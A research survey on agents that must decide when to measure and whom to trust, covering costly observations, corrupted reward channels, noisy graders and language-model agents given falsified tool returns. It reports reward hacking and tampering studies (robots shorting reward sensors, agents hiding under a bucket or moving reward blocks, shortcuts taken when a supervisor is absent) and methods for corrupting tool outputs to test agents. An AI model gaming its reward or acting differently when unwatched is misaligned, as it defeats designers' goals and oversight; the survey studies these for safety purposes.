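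They tested this on a small gamble. The agent's first move leads to a good state with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, and the agent must measure to find out which. It can then continue, which earns 1 from the good state and 0 from the bad one, or go back and try again. Continuing without measuring earns 0.8 on average. An agent that always measures, and goes back from the bad state, earns an average of 1 − 1.25c, where c is the reward deducted for each measurement. Measuring is therefore better when c is below 0.16.

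| Price of measuring | Best possible average return | Act-Then-Measure: return (measurements per episode) | AMRL-Q: return (measurements per episode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.93 (1.34) | 0.82 (0) |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.86 (1.14) | 0.80 (0) |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 (0.16) | 0.78 (0) |

The return of 0.82 in the last row is above the best possible average by chance, because the results cover only the last 50 episodes of five runs. Act-Then-Measure mostly measured when measuring was worth the price. Near the break-even price, it stopped measuring too early, as did a planning method that requires more computation.

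On a 4 × 4 Frozen Lake, the same agent made no measurements when its moves were predictable and reached the goal every time. When each move was equally likely to take it one square or two, it made about three measurements per episode and scored 0.65, while AMRL-Q scored 0.41. On the standard slippery version, where moves often go sideways, every method scored close to zero.

Act-Then-Measure chooses an action as if all uncertainty will disappear at the next step, and only then decides whether to measure. It can therefore pick a route that needs a measurement at every step over one that earns very slightly less reward but needs none. Krale and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is never more than the penalty for measuring at every step.

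### Looking less often

These methods use tables of states, which limits them to small problems. Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave standard neural-network agents the same choice. An agent that doesn't measure receives its last measurement again, flagged as stale. Agents trained this way made up to 50% fewer measurements. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, one of them learned to measure at every other step under all three measurement penalties tested.

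*Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn, 2023) compares this one-step design with DMSOA, a multi-step agent that chooses an action and how many times to repeat it before measuring again. DMSOA measured less often than the one-step agent in Cartpole (on about 44% of steps, against 73%) and Lunar Lander (39% against 75%). In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm above a line, DMSOA measured more often (69% against 49%) but reached the line sooner. It also landed more spacecraft in Lunar Lander and won more points in the video game Pong.

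The one-step agent often stopped measuring once it seemed to be on course for success. If it was wrong, it took much longer to finish or lost the point, because it was relying on an old reading and its own forecast and could not tell that something had changed.

The payment scheme can also distort what such an agent learns. The researchers gave a bonus for each step without a measurement instead of charging for measurements, which can reward an agent for taking longer. In Lunar Lander, the one-step agent landed less often than DMSOA but earned a slightly higher total reward because it stayed in the air longer.

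### Measurements that are always right

In all these experiments, a measurement that the agent pays for reveals the true state. This assumption is explicit in the field's name for the setting, the "action-contingent noiselessly observable" Markov decision process. The experiments therefore test whether an agent learns when to measure, but they can't test whether it learns when to distrust a measurement.

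Some of the methods assume that measurements are correct. After a measurement, Act-Then-Measure assigns probability 1 to the state that the measurement shows. If the sensor began to report the wrong square, the agent would be certain that it was on that square and would use the false reading to update its estimates of where its actions lead. The one-step agent's flag solves a different problem and would not reveal a stuck sensor, which does not mark its old values as old.

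Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues write that always being able to see the true state makes their problem significantly easier than an ordinary POMDP, and Krale and colleagues leave noisy measurements to future work. Assuming exact measurements is reasonable for a laboratory whose instruments are accurate but expensive. But what an agent learns with exact checks may not carry over to fallible ones. A dog trained with an exact pressure gauge would learn to pay up to 0.92 for a check after an untouched "high", and would waste that money if the check were a second barometer.

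### Buying accuracy

Unlike the studies with exact measurements, *How to miss data?* (Koseoglu and Ozcelikkale, 2020) lets a pendulum-balancing agent set the noise in its readings of angle and speed, from zero to 20% of their range, and gives it a bonus for accepting more noise. The agent chose accurate readings when the pendulum was nearly upright and moving slowly, because one bad push there could make it fall. In a second version, the agent had to choose between a perfect reading and none. It took 101 of 200 possible readings and needed 47 steps on average to bring the pendulum upright, compared with 43 for an agent that received every reading.

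*Learning to Observe with Reinforcement Learning* (Koseoglu, Kunduracioglu and Özçelikkale, 2021) extended this to separate accuracy settings for position and velocity. In one task, a car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb another. The agent chose the most accurate readings near the top of the first hill, where it has to be sure it has gone far enough, and the noisiest around its starting point. Its average score was 94, the same as with exact readings. When it could only choose between a perfect reading and none, it skipped about half the readings, wherever the car was. The researchers explain that an agent with perfect readings can work out its position from the last reading and its own action, whereas an agent with noisy readings has to discover that they are uncertain and compensate.

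This comes closer to a test of trust, but the agent with adjustable noise is memoryless and gets no record of the accuracy it chose. So although it has learned where errors are harmful, it can't give a reading less weight for being less accurate.

Control theorists have long studied the choice between sensors of different quality. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes a controller that switches between an accurate, expensive sensor and a noisy, cheap one while tracking its belief about the system's state. As in the tiger problem, the controller starts with a model of each sensor's noise.

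### Checks that are both costly and fallible

*Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* (Krale, Simão and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent may check less, rather than more, when it is unsure how its surroundings work, and proposes a correction whose extra cost is bounded. Planning for the worst case can reduce checking. If a robot thinks the chance of ice on a bridge could be anything from 0.3 to 1, and prepares for the worst, it acts as if ice were certain and sees no benefit in testing the surface.

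Recent work has modelled the drawbacks of measuring more realistically, but has mostly assumed that measurements are exact. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, consider measurements that may do harm later. They tested their method on a digital health application that decides when to send users an intervention and when to survey them about their health. In their model, a measurement reveals the user's true state, although survey answers can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) covers sensing that may be "costly or unreliable", but models this as observations that arrive only some of the time, depending on what the agent does.

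The tiger problem remains the usual test with checks that are noisy and reduce the agent's reward. *Convex Is Back* (2025) trains deep reinforcement-learning agents on it at several levels of listening accuracy and compares their policies with the optimal ones. These agents receive the probability that the tiger is behind a given door, so they only have to learn how sure to be before opening one. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) uses the version with 85% listening accuracy to test language-model agents equipped with a separate belief tracker. Neither design requires the agent to work out how reliable its hearing is.

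*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cautions that giving an agent a sensing action does not show that it learns to use the action when it needs information. If the checks are fallible, the agent would also have to learn how far to trust each answer. A small change to the tiger problem could test both. Listening would be 85% accurate for one long run of games and 65% accurate for another, and the agent would not be told which. Once the agent has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other, opening the other door is worth +6.7 on average in the first run and −14.7 in the second, so no fixed rule suits both.

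An agent with a memory would have two ways to find out which run it was in. Two sounds in a row agree 74.5% of the time at the higher accuracy and 54.5% at the lower, so frequent disagreement suggests the lower accuracy. Opening a door is more informative, because the reward reveals where the tiger was and therefore which of the earlier sounds were wrong. But this works only if the reward is correct, and the agent has no second instrument to check it.

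## When the faulty reading is the reward

If an ice sensor is wrong, a robot that follows it loses reward, and training can use that loss to change how the robot responds to the sensor. But the reward is also a reading. Designers may want a robot to keep a house clean, while the learning algorithm receives a number from a camera, a program or a person's rating. Training uses only that number, so if it is too high, the loss L in the formula ε × L is zero or negative, however often the reward is wrong.

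In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) separate robustness problems from specification problems by whether the agent earns more reward for solving them. An agent that copes better with a bad sensor earns more reward, so training favours the improvement, but an agent with a faulty reward has no incentive to correct it.

### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this with a corrupt reward Markov decision process, in which every state s has two rewards. The true reward Ṙ(s) is what the designers care about. The agent receives only the observed reward

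R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

where the corruption function Cₛ turns the true reward in state s into the number the agent sees. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. In the shower, Cₛ turns every true reward into 1. Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew from the start which world it was in.

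Suppose the robot can stand in the shower for an observed reward of 1 per step, or bake cakes for 0.5. In one world both rewards are correct. In another, the shower's true reward is 0 and baking is still worth 0.5. The robot receives identical data in both worlds, so any policy behaves the same way in both, even if it remembers everything it has observed. If the robot spends a share x of its time in the shower, its regret per step is 0.5(1 − x) in the first world and 0.5x in the second. These add up to 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more. Dividing its time equally gives the robot a regret of 0.25 in either world, half the worst case for a robot that always does the same thing.

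Experience doesn't help either, because every observation is equally likely in both worlds. Under Bayes' rule, the robot's belief therefore doesn't change. If it starts out 70% sure that the shower's reward is real, it will still be 70% sure after a million steps.

The no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues extends this to the general case. If rewards take evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and the agent cannot rule out any true reward function or corruption function, then every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy. They don't find this surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. The theorem is useful mainly because it means designers have to say what connection they are assuming.

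Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q of the states outside a known safe set are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even under these generous assumptions, two kinds of agent suffer nearly the maximum regret in some problems. One maximizes observed reward, so it heads for the shower even if its data show that the reward there is false. The other treats observed reward purely as evidence and maximizes the true reward it expects. It would avoid a state it had identified as corrupt, but when it can't identify any, it settles on a state whose observed reward seems the best sign of high true reward, and that state may be corrupt.

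### Looking at a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other evidence that could show the reward is inflated. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" learning, in which the agent also gets information about a state while in another state. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot might ask a person what the true reward for showering is.

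The smallest example has two states, at most one of them corrupt. Every reward is 0 or 1, and the agent observes 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. If the agent can observe both rewards from each state and the two sets of observations agree, the observed rewards must be correct, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. An ordinary agent sees each reward only from the state it belongs to. It can rule out (1, 0) as the true pair of rewards, but (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) remain possible.

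In general, the agent that treats reward as evidence can bring its average regret down to zero if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. When it observes a reward from 2q + 1 states, most of those observations are always correct. An ordinary agent can observe each state's reward from only one state, so it meets these conditions only if there is no corruption.

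Everitt and colleagues suggest using careful human evaluations, which the agent could receive once it is back in the laboratory, and stories that convey human values. Inferring the reward from a person's actions is a borderline case because those actions mostly provide information about nearby states.

The majority vote works only if the errors depend on where the agent is, like those of a sensor that fails in the shower. If the person in the kitchen is mistaken about showering, the robot will get the same wrong answer in every room. Agreement between rooms is then no evidence that the answer is right, as with the echo in the tiger problem.

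### Choosing at random among good-looking states

When no second source is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest giving up some optimization. Their quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

Suppose there are 1,000 states and one is corrupt. The theorem sets δ at 1 − √(q/|S|), where q is the number of corrupt states and |S| is the total number of states, which gives about 0.968. The theorem assumes that high rewards are common, so at least 32 states have a true reward of at least δ, and at most one other state falsely appears to. The agent therefore has at most about a 3% chance of choosing the corrupt state. Its regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))², or about 0.06 per step, while the other two agents could have a regret close to 1.

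They tested this on a small grid. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and empty tiles had 0.1. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The table gives averages over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
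| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Softmax Q-learning randomizes each move, favouring those with higher estimated value, but it still spent most of its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilising, which randomizes the destination instead, worked much better. All three values of δ admit the same tiles, so the differences between them are probably chance. The averages are about what we would expect if the agent settled permanently on the corrupt tile in one run in five. Quantilising limits how often a false reward does harm, but it doesn't help the agent recognize one, and it works poorly when corrupt states are common or good ones are rare.

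### Buckets and blocks

Leike and colleagues built a gridworld in which an agent waters tomatoes by walking over them. At each step, every tomato has a 3% chance of drying out, and the agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One cell contains a bucket. When the agent steps there, the bucket covers its head and all the tomatoes look watered to it. The researchers track both the return, which is the sum of the observed rewards, and a hidden performance score based on how many tomatoes really are watered.

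A2C and Rainbow, an extension of DQN, trained for a million steps. Both learned to use the bucket, and earned high returns but poor performance scores. A2C had learned not to press the barometer's button because pressing it led to wet walks, but using the bucket doesn't reduce its reward.

Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters everything. An agent with a memory could find out. After 30 steps under the bucket, about 60% of the tomatoes that were wet at the start would look dry as soon as the agent stepped out, whereas a sprinkler would have left nearly all of them wet. But detecting the false reading wouldn't give the agent a reason to stay out, because training would still reward it for tomatoes that only look watered.

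*AI Safety Gridworlds* builds the fault into a single cell. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) instead send all feedback through objects that the agent can move. The agent's task is to collect apples in simulated 3D rooms, and the distance between two blocks encodes its current reward. Moving one block changes the reading temporarily, and moving the other changes it permanently. The researchers measure the agent's true return. They also measure the corruption of each pair of blocks, the difference between the value written to it and the value the agent reads. They need both measures because an agent can also knock a block by accident while exploring.

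The paper describes three agents. The first, trained on the reward reading, went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. The second learned to copy a demonstrator, whose actions it also received through a block. It collected apples and left the blocks alone, but scored somewhat less than the demonstrator. The third received advice on how good each action was and maximized that advice one step at a time. It collected apples until it happened to come close to a block, then picked the block up.

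*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies decoupling to such advice. The agent asks for feedback on an action drawn separately from the one it takes. If the action it takes disturbs the blocks, the agent credits the inflated number to an unrelated action, so the number does not systematically reinforce the disturbance.

### Language models in the gridworlds

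Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and tested four language models from 2025 without further training. In the tomato gridworld, the highest possible scores are roughly 55 observed and 15 hidden.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
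| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the bucket. This is weaker evidence than the original result, because the prompts left out both the aim and the reward. A model that steps on an unfamiliar symbol to see what it does will also produce a gap. Even GPT-5-mini got only a quarter of the observed reward available. Good scores can also be misleading. In a gridworld that tests whether agents accept being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the switch-off tile for an item to collect.

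Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on four other gridworlds. Observed reward rose, but hidden performance did not improve and sometimes fell. They blame poor exploration, since a model that starts out competent settles on a rewarding strategy before it finds the safe one. Poor exploration can't be the whole explanation. In one of the gridworlds, a shortcut incurs a penalty only when a supervisor is present, although the designers never want the agent to take it. Even an agent that found the safe route would have no reward-based reason to keep using it when the supervisor was away.

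A second signal can give an agent a reason to distrust its reward. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), a language model plans a route, reviews the outcome and writes rules for its next attempt. In one gridworld, the direct route to the goal pushes a box irretrievably into a corner. That route earns 45 points of visible reward but only 35 on the hidden score, while a detour earns 43 on both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash typically ended up taking the direct route when they could review only their reward, but the detour when they also received one bit per step that marked dangerous actions.

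Gallego also concludes that reflecting only on reward makes agents exploit it more, but the evidence for this is mixed. In a boat race, Claude's hidden score fell from 20 to a median of −10, but its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5. This looks more like a bad inference than successful exploitation.

The danger signal didn't have to be perfect. When half of all harmless steps also set off a warning, the hidden score fell by 15% on average across five gridworlds, but by 59% in the one with the absent supervisor. However, the signal never missed a real danger, and Gallego told the model that warnings might be noisy. The signal was also derived from the hidden score, so the agent had a source close to the truth.

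### Graders that make mistakes

Developers often train language models on problems with checkable answers. A program or a second model grades each answer, and the grade is the reward. Both kinds of grader make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based maths checker had rejected were correct. Model graders tend instead to accept wrong answers, and may do so because an answer opens with a promise to reason step by step.

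Let ρ₀ be the chance that the grader accepts a wrong answer and ρ₁ the chance that it rejects a correct one. A wrong answer then earns ρ₀ on average and a correct one 1 − ρ₁, so correct answers still earn more as long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1. If both rates are known and don't depend on the answer, Cai and colleagues can remove the bias:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ₀) ÷ (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an accepted answer receives a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. The average reward is then exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so the formula in effect corrects the grader as one would correct a miscalibrated instrument.

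The grades alone aren't enough to estimate the error rates, because a weak model and a strict grader can both produce a low pass rate. Cai and colleagues therefore send a random sample of rejected answers to a second, small language model to estimate ρ₁, and use a version of the correction that needs only that rate. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on six maths benchmarks was 43.1% with this method, 41.1% with the rule-based checker alone, and 29.6% with a language model as the only grader.

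Training can tolerate some error without correction, but how much depends on the kind of error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. With probability p, they reversed the test results for all the attempts together, making a new random draw each time the problem came up. This reverses every comparison, so in the simplest case the average learning signal shrinks to 1 − 2p of its normal size but keeps its direction. The final score stayed within one percentage point of noise-free training up to p = 0.2 and within about two at 0.3, but dropped substantially at 0.4. Because each setting had only a few runs, the true loss at 0.2 could be almost three points.

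Real graders don't err at random. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with the judgements of a 4-billion-parameter model, the programmer's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. There was only one run per judge, so it's unclear which differences between the judges mattered. Plesner and colleagues don't claim to have found a general threshold for tolerable error or to have shown robustness to persistent biases.

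Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier reports that models learn about as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. They found correct answers mixed into the supposedly wrong data. After they removed these, models trained on the wrong answers did 8–10% worse on maths than models trained on correct ones. In a task that involved turning questions into database queries, real annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12%. Existing algorithms meant to tolerate noise did no better than basic GRPO.

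The two 2026 results conflict less than their titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues redraw their errors each time a problem appears, so the errors tend to cancel out. When an answer key contains a mistake, the correct solution to that problem always fails and the same wrong answer always passes, so more practice makes the wrong answer more likely.

Researchers still disagree about whether a better algorithm can compensate for faulty rewards. Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on an answer's formatting and stayed the same each time that answer appeared. Uncorrected training lowered the average maths score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 20.3% to 17.6%, while their corrections raised it to between 31% and 32%. However, these errors were scattered over many possible answers and did not consistently favour one wrong answer per problem. An average error rate can't show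 which entries in an answer key are wrong, so someone has to check the entries against another source.

### What it takes to distrust a reading

Bayes' rule gives the condition in its general form. If y is a new observation, then

odds that the reading is false, after y = odds before × P(y | reading false) ÷ P(y | reading true)

For the robot that knows only its own rewards, the last two probabilities are always equal, so the odds never change. Suppose it starts out undecided about whether the shower's reward is false, and a person in the kitchen tells it that showering is worthless. If the robot has reason to think the person is right nine times in ten, the probability that the reward is false rises to 0.9. If, for all it knows, the person is as likely to be wrong as right, the probability stays at 0.5. The robot can't use the shower's reward to find out how reliable the person is, because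 that reward is what it is trying to check. A learner can come to distrust a reading only by comparing it with something else it has been given reason to trust.

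## Language-model agents given wrong tool returns

A tool return is the result a language-model agent gets from a tool such as a search engine or calculator. It is a reading in the same sense as the barometer's "high", and the hidden state is the true answer. The return can be wrong because a web page is out of date, a program has a bug or another model misread a document, and such errors often look like ordinary results. When the agent looks up a fact, it can often compare the result with what it learned in training. It can also do some of the arithmetic that it sends to a calculator.

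In these experiments, the model makes a sensible tool call but gets a wrong return. This is a different problem from pointless searches, which a model can learn to make from an irrelevant tag. The experiments test models after training, so they show how the models respond to wrong returns but not which part of training is responsible.

### How to corrupt a tool

Researchers build such a test from a task with a known answer. They let the tool produce a correct return, change only the part that bears on the answer, and check whether the false content appears in the agent's reply. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 models and three tools in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*.

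The first tool was web search. The agents chose their own queries to answer 418 factual questions. Another language model rewrote the search results to support a false answer and remove the correct one. The false answer was either plausible, invented, or the answer to a different question. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, the invented one was "Teslan Fengrave", and the one from a different question was "11".

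The second tool was a sub-agent, a language model that does part of the main agent's work. The agents had to summarize papers and novels, and the sub-agent returned five sentences on each, without the source text. The researchers either replaced a main claim with a false one or added a false claim to the true ones.

The third tool ran programs the agents wrote to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor fixed for each problem, and in half of the problems they also reversed the sign.

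The adoption rate is how often an agent puts the false content into its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the agent answers correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Tool and error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search: plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search: invented answer | 36.9% | 26.8% |
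| Search: answer to a different question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent: main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent: false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Program: wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Program: wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

The agents weighed search answers at least roughly against what they knew rather than simply deferring to them, since they adopted the three kinds of answer at different rates. They adopted invented answers more often than unrelated ones, probably because an unfamiliar name could belong to a real person, while a number in place of a name is plainly wrong.

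No model resisted errors from all three tools, and a model that did well with one tool did not necessarily do well with another. Muse Glimmer 30B, for example, adopted 4.9% of the smaller program errors but 67.7% of the plausible search errors. Larger models and models that reason at length before answering generally did better. The version of Qwen3 30B that reasons at length adopted 63.1% of plausible search errors, compared with 81.9% for the version that does not.

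Many of the 14 are small or inexpensive models, so Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted between 48.9% and 59.3% of plausible false answers, with override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%, so the problem is not confined to small models. The test had only 90 questions, each run once, which is too few to rank the four models. For example, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

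Errors from two tools can also add up. In one set of 54 tasks, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. When both tools returned correct results, the models answered correctly 98.4% of the time with web search and 98.8% with a sub-agent. When both tools were corrupted, these figures fell to 19.8% and 26.2%.

### When deferring makes sense

People give agents tools because the agents don't know everything, so following a tool isn't a mistake in itself. Suppose a search gives the right answer with probability s, the agent's own answer is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree,

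odds that the search is right rather than the agent = s(1 − m) ÷ (m(1 − s))

These odds favour the search whenever s is greater than m. If the search is right 95% of the time and the agent 55% of the time, about the average for the 14 models without a tool, the odds are about 16 to 1 in favour of the search. If the agent's answer instead has a 99% chance of being right, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of the agent.

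A high override rate therefore doesn't prove over-trust. The rate is measured only on questions the agent can answer correctly on its own, and the agent doesn't know which ones those are. An agent that was right 55% of the time but couldn't tell when would do best to follow a more accurate search every time, and its override rate would be 100%.

In one of the additional tests, for example, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents they hadn't seen, with the help of a sub-agent's reading report. Their override rate was 91.9%. But without the report they got only 40.3% of the questions right, and guessing among four options would get 25%, so many of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses. They had good reason to believe a report from a model that had read the document.

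The search test was also probably harsher than most searches. The correct answer was missing from the results, so searching again with new wording could only confirm the false answer, like the echo in the tiger problem. An agent that doesn't know this will reasonably treat agreement between several pages as support for that answer.

Showing over-trust requires questions on which the agent has good reason to be confident. The search questions were labelled by how quickly their answers change. If agents defer to search results because facts may have changed since training, they should defer least when a fact can't change. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fits this pattern, with an override rate of 20.8% for answers that never change and 48.1% for those that change fast. Over all 14 models, though, the rate was 53.9% for answers that never change, 53.6% for slow-changing ones and 56.1% for fast-changing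 ones. GPT-OSS 20B had its highest rate, 80.6%, for answers that never change, compared with 50.0% for fast-changing ones. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after the corrupted search several named Albert II, a monkey whose flight never reached orbit.

Changing facts can't explain the unrelated answers either. An election could produce a chancellor the model has never heard of, conceivably even one called Teslan Fengrave, but not one called 11. Here m should be close to 1, because the agent can reject the answer without knowing who the chancellor is. Some unrelated answers were less obviously wrong, since a year can by chance be replaced with another year, or a name with another name. Still, an adoption rate of 12.6% for such errors is hard to defend.

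The arithmetic results separate the models more clearly. A working Python program is more reliable than a language model's own arithmetic, so an agent should normally believe the program's output. But the agent can check a sum itself, and it can tell that a positive number raised to a power can't be negative. Gemma 4 31B behaved as though it made such checks. In the test with smaller errors, it adopted none of the false sums and no result with a reversed sign. Yet it adopted 48% of all false results for powers. About half of all false results for powers had the correct sign, so it must have adopted nearly all the ones it couldn't rule out by sign.

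GPT-5.4 nano, by contrast, adopted 53.3% of the false sums, and the rate was the same for sums it could do unaided. It also accepted 43.8% of results with a reversed sign. It is fair to call this over-trust, but not Gemma's acceptance of wrong powers, because an agent that can't check a calculation has little reason to doubt a working program.

### The same number from a user

Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the same false numbers without the tool. The models adopted the false number in 40.2% of cases when the tool returned it, 3.8% when it appeared under the heading "Context", and 1.8% when the user stated it in the question. On problems the models could solve unaided, the rate was 39.4% when the tool returned the number and 0.2% when the user stated it.

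Part of the gap is reasonable, since a program deserves more trust than a bare claim about the result of a multiplication. The conditions also differed in that, with the tool, the model had written the program itself and had been instructed to use the tool. Some of the 40.2% may therefore reflect obedience to the instructions more than trust in the number. The comparison does show that these models accepted false numbers from the tool even where they were able to reject them.

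There was no such gap for search results. Adoption was 75.4% when the agent searched and 77.4% when the user pasted in what they had "found online". This makes sense if the models were responding to the web pages, which were the source in both conditions.

In another experiment, models believed the user too readily. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) gave four open models sensor data that conflicted with a user's statement. For example, a smartwatch's motion data might indicate walking while the user claimed to be sitting at a desk. The model had to choose among four answers, and the sensor data always supported the correct one.

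| Sensor data | Answers that followed the sensors | Answers that followed the user |
|---|---|---|
| Motion statistics as raw numbers | 0–1.6% | 90–100% |
| Log of smart-home events | 8.3–37.5% | 62.5–91.7% |
| Health measurements with labels and normal values | 5.0–55.0% | 0–15.0% |

The ranges cover the four models. In the health task, many of the answers matched neither source.

Zhang and colleagues think the models followed the user because they couldn't make use of figures such as an average acceleration of 0.2801, not because they distrusted the sensors. Given only the sensor data, two of the models were right 28.6% to 40.5% of the time, little better than guessing. By the rule above, following the user was sensible, because the sensor data helped the models so little and people usually know whether they are sitting down.

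Format may be only part of the explanation. When the researchers translated the numbers into words, one model's accuracy rose only from 4.0% to 15.5%, and another's stayed at 15.1%. The translation may have been poor, though, and the health task differed from the motion task in more than format. All four models were also small (the largest has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time), so the results may not hold for models that are better at reading tables of numbers.

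In both experiments, how much a model relied on a source seems to have depended on whether the model could evaluate the content itself. Neither experiment varied how often a source was right, so neither tested whether a model can learn from experience which source to rely on.

### Worse than having no tool

An agent that follows a bad tool may do worse than an agent with no tool. To measure this, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, kept the agent, its instructions and its options the same and varied only whether the tool returned correct evidence, no evidence or misleading evidence. The misleading evidence in the main experiment was paragraphs from pages other than the one the agent asked for, and in a small calculator test it was results that were wrong by about 10%.

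In HotpotQA, the question-answering task, the agent must combine facts from several pages. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the words of its answer match those of the correct answer. In FEVER, the agent must judge whether evidence supports a claim. The figures for FEVER and the calculator are percentages of correct answers.

| Task and model | Correct returns | No evidence | Misleading returns |
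|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| Calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, agents did worse with misleading tool returns than with none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual way to evaluate a tool, by how much it helps when it works, overstates its value.

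It is less clear that the agents in the first four rows believed what they read. FEVER has at most three verdicts, so random guessing would get about a third of the claims right, far more than 3.1% or 11.0%. Many of the agents may have given no usable verdict. Others may have replied that there was not enough information, which is a sensible response to irrelevant paragraphs but counts as wrong if the real evidence settles the claim. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of the 8 allowed steps, and the researchers describe it as floundering. An agent that keeps searching until it runs out of steps may doubt every page it receives. Its mistake is failing to stop and answer from memory, which it did reasonably well when the tool returned nothing.

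The calculator test is better evidence that agents believe false tool returns, because a number 10% too high gives the agent no reason to keep looking. The test was only a pilot with 100 problems and one small model.

Wrong returns also did less harm when only the first search failed and later ones returned correct evidence. In that case, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 22.3 when it had no evidence. A filter that repeated each query and compared the results rejected nearly all the corrupted returns for this model, but the performance gain was limited because the agent then had to rely on its own knowledge.

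These models date from 2024 or earlier, and all but GPT-4o are small. The newer search test allows a rough comparison, although it wasn't designed for one. Grok 4.6 answered 70.0% of the 90 questions correctly without a tool. With corrupted search, it received the false answer on all 90 questions and adopted it on 48.9%, so it can have been right on at most 51.1%. Plausible false results were therefore probably worse than no search for at least one recent model.

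### Noticing without acting

An agent may accept a false tool return because it doesn't suspect an error, or because it has doubts but uses the return anyway. Several kinds of evidence suggest the second explanation holds for at least some models.

Agents in the 14-model study often made more tool calls when the returns were false, especially with the program. A second call is a natural way to check a suspicious result, but it was useless here because the researchers had applied the same factor to every output for a given problem.

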